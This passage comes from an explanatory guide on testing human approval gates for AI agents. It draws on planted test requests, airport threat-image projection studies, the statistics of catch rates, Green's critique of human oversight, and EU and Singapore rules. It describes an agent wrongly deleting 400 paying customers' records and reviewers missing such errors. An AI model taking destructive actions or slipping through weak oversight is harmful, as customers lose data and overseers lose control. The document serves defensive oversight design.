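| False alarm rate | Harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests shown | 5 of 990, or 0.5% |
| Decision time | Time from opening a request to answering it | Median of 40 seconds |
| Time to discovery | Time from the first wrong action until someone notices | 24 hours |
| Share of harm prevented | Harm that never happened ÷ harm that would have happened if nobody had stepped in | 280 of 400 wrong emails, or 70% |
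| Requests per hour | Requests that reach one person ÷ hours worked | 10 in 8 hours, or 1.25 |

The 70% comes from stopping the customer run after three of the ten email batches. By then the agent had deleted the records of all 400 paying customers, so the stop prevented 0% of the wrong deletions, even if a backup restores them all. A company that counts repairs as prevention won't notice that its people are stepping in later and later.

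Decision time is useful mainly for detecting haste. If it takes three minutes to read the payment dates, an engineer who approves the list after four seconds hasn't read them. But a long decision time may only mean that the engineer stepped away.

The average time to discovery leaves out errors that nobody has found. To look for those, someone who didn't review the work should examine a random sample of it in full. Suppose an engineer approves 1,000 requests in a month and correctly refuses three. A colleague re-examines 200 of the approved requests and finds one that was harmful. That suggests the engineer approved about five harmful requests and caught three of eight, or 38%. But with only one harmful request in the sample, the engineer could have approved anywhere from one to about 27. Planting harmful requests gives a better estimate, because the company knows how many it planted.

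### Why the approval rate proves little

Suppose two engineers each answer 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and both approve 98.6%. The first reads carefully and refuses nine harmful requests and five harmless ones. The second refuses 14 requests at random and will probably approve all 10 harmful ones.

A lower approval rate doesn't necessarily mean better oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Under some of them, including guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, an algorithm's decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with it too often. An engineer could avoid that classification by refusing a few harmless requests. Green also points out that people often override algorithms for the worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations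 to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used a technique called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the machine notifies screeners when they catch an inserted threat, miss one, or raise an alarm when none was inserted. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

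*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses 1.2 million threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines inserted these images into the X-ray images of about 2.9% of bags. When a screener reported one, the machine removed it and the screener examined the bag again, so the test couldn't hide a real weapon.

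The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had about 46% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images, so people who catch 90% of planted requests may catch less than 90% of real dangers.

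It is less clear whether the tests make people better at the job. The average score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. In an earlier study they cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that such images could undermine the technique.

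Planted threats can also show when attention declines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an airport security research centre, describes a study in which detection under a high workload started to fall after ten minutes, dropping by 2% and then faster as the shift went on. A company that found a similar decline in its reviews of approval requests would have good reason to schedule shorter sessions.

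Airports need many tests to rank individual screeners. During the first half-year, Buser and colleagues needed 93 inserted threats per person for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year they needed 189, because most screeners were scoring near the maximum. If tests were added at the airport's rate, an engineer who answers 10 requests a day would take about 345 working days to see 100 of them. Most companies should therefore pool results across engineers and use them to judge the approval gate instead of each individual.

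### Running a seeded test on agent approvals

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used one planted command per person. The procedure below adapts that method and the airport's for everyday use.

1. Write the test requests. Base them on mistakes that have happened or nearly happened, and include subtle ones, such as a deletion list with 400 recent payers on it. A test that contains only obviously dangerous commands can't show whether people catch a bad definition of "inactive".

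2. Make sure that a test request can't run. The approval software should create the request itself, and the "approve" button should only record the answer. Don't tell the agent to propose something harmful, because it might then do it.

3. Add harmless requests that look similar. Otherwise, someone who refuses everything unusual will get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, partly because screeners also rejected bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

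4. Tell people that tests happen, but not when. The airport's screeners knew about theirs. People should also know how the company will use the results.

5. Spread the tests at random across the day and across busy and quiet periods. Record how many requests the person had already answered and what else they were working on.

6. Reveal the test as soon as the person answers, and then show the real request. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as tests may assume a bag is safe once the machine tells them there is no test in it. The message should therefore remind the person that the next request is real and could also be harmful.

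7. Replace easy tests and pause testing during real incidents. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

Test requests count towards the daily alert budget. If one request in 30 is a test, someone with a limit of 10 alerts a day sees a test about every three working days.

Planted requests test only the approval gate. To test whether it can stop an agent, a company can run a drill similar to the covert tests airports use to check things the images can't, such as hand searches. The company gives the agent a copy of the customer database, a query with a known mistake and a mail service that delivers only to a test inbox. It then measures how long the engineer takes to notice the first wrong email, how long the agent takes to stop and whether the backup works.

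### How much 20 tests can show

Suppose reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted requests. The best estimate of the catch rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If the true rate were 12%, reviewers would have only about a 2.5% chance of catching six or more, and if it were 54%, they would have about the same chance of catching six or fewer.

| Requests caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
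|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12–54% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |

A wide interval can still be enough to make a decision. In the earlier example, a wrong deletion list carried an expected loss of $153.60 and a proper review cost $5, so the review pays for itself if reviewers catch more than about 3% of wrong lists. The company should therefore keep the review even if the catch rate is 12%, the low end of the interval. But the example assumed a catch rate of 60%, which is above the whole interval. Even at 54%, the high end, reviewers would miss nearly half of wrong lists, so the company also needs another safeguard, such as the software test for recent payments.

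Small tests are worse at showing whether a change has helped. Suppose the company starts sending requests at quieter moments, and reviewers then catch 11 of 20 instead of 6. The catch rate has apparently risen by 25 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 55. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 55%, the company would need about 60 tests before the change and 60 after.

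These calculations treat every test as independent. If one engineer answers all 20, or the same request appears several times, the result is weaker evidence of how the whole team would do.

### What a failed test means

An overseer who fails a test may lack any of the four things Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effectiveness: the power to change the outcome (causal power), enough knowledge (epistemic access), self-control, and fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so "effective" means effective enough for the situation.

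A reviewer who misses a test may have lacked information or attention. To find out which, the company can show them the same request again, with plenty of time to review it. If they now see the problem, they probably weren't paying enough attention the first time. If they still approve it, the request probably doesn't contain enough information, or they don't know enough about the customers.

A stopping drill tests causal power. Intentions are harder to test, but a company can look for conflicts of interest. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also make sure that the hiring software is fair. An engineer who must finish the customer clean-up by Friday has a reason to approve the list, so someone else should review it. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they then have to file a report. Refusing an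 agent's request should therefore take no more work than approving it.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

According to Green, most evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. Green argues that these policies therefore make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame for failures onto the people overseeing them.

One of Green's examples is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to deploy the system.

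A company could do the same with an agent by giving it full access to a live database, asking an engineer to approve hundreds of deletion commands, and blaming the engineer when a harmful one gets through.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since people have caught automated systems' errors in some settings. Green himself cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence mostly concerns people judging an algorithm's predictions, which are usually more accurate than their own. Someone reviewing a customer list may have information the agent lacks, and wrongly refusing a request usually only causes a delay. But the low catch rate in Anthropic's study suggests that Green's concern applies to agents too.

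Sterz and colleagues also give a reason not to blame the overseer. They count a person as morally responsible for reducing a risk only if that person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An engineer who saw only a command to delete 500 records, and had no way to know that some of the customers were paying, wasn't responsible for missing them, though the managers who designed the gate may have been. A company could still blame its engineer, and Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility can work differently.

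Green would keep people involved, but he would make government agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Companies can follow the same order by testing the approval gate before giving the agent access to live data. If reviewers miss too many planted requests, the company should first restrict the agent's access or improve the gate, rather than discipline the reviewers. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but 20 tests are too few to identify a weak reviewer reliably.

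Testing can't answer all of Green's objection. He argues that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to systems that nobody should use, such as those that violate human rights. Similarly, a high catch rate doesn't show that a company should have given the task to an agent.

### What current rules require about timing

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, which include many that screen job applicants. An agent that cleans up a customer database would probably not count. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

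- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally specify when a person must approve an action, how quickly a stop must work or what share of errors people must catch. But for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

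An approval gate alone would therefore probably not be enough for a high-risk agent that works for long stretches, because the overseer also needs a way to interrupt it. The requirement for a safe state is another reason to build safe stopping points into a run.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set later dates without changing the wording of Article 14:

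| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

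Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. This addresses part of Green's concern, because a company couldn't avoid the rules just by adding a reviewer. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

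Singapore's framework specifically for AI agents is a set of guidelines dating from 22 January 2026, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required" and to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data from the start. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that the guidelines recommend regular audits, real-time monitoring, and human oversight that allows for people's tendency to rely too much on automation. Seeded tests would be one way to carry out such an audit.

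### Warning signs and what to change

| Warning sign | Change of timing to try |
|---|---|
| The catch rate falls late in the day or after many requests | Put important reviews first and shorten review sessions |
| Reviewers miss planted mistakes even when they take their time | Move the review to a point where they can see actual results, but before any serious action |
| People answer faster than they could have read the request | Remove routine gates and review that work after the run, if someone can undo it |
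| Customers find errors before reviewers do | Add a progress check before the first action that affects customers |
| The agent stops only after the harm is done | Hold the action at a gate, or leave more time between batches |
| People correct the same misunderstanding in run after run | Settle that question before the work starts |
| Requests wait for hours and then get approved all at once | Run the agent when a reviewer is available |
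| Reviewers catch nearly all planted mistakes, and full audits find hardly any real ones | Lengthen the interval between checks that don't protect an irreversible action |

A company should repeat the tests after it changes the model, the approval screen or the reviewers, and whenever requests per hour rise sharply. It should also keep testing as the agent improves, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and planted mistakes may become almost the only ones reviewers can practise on.
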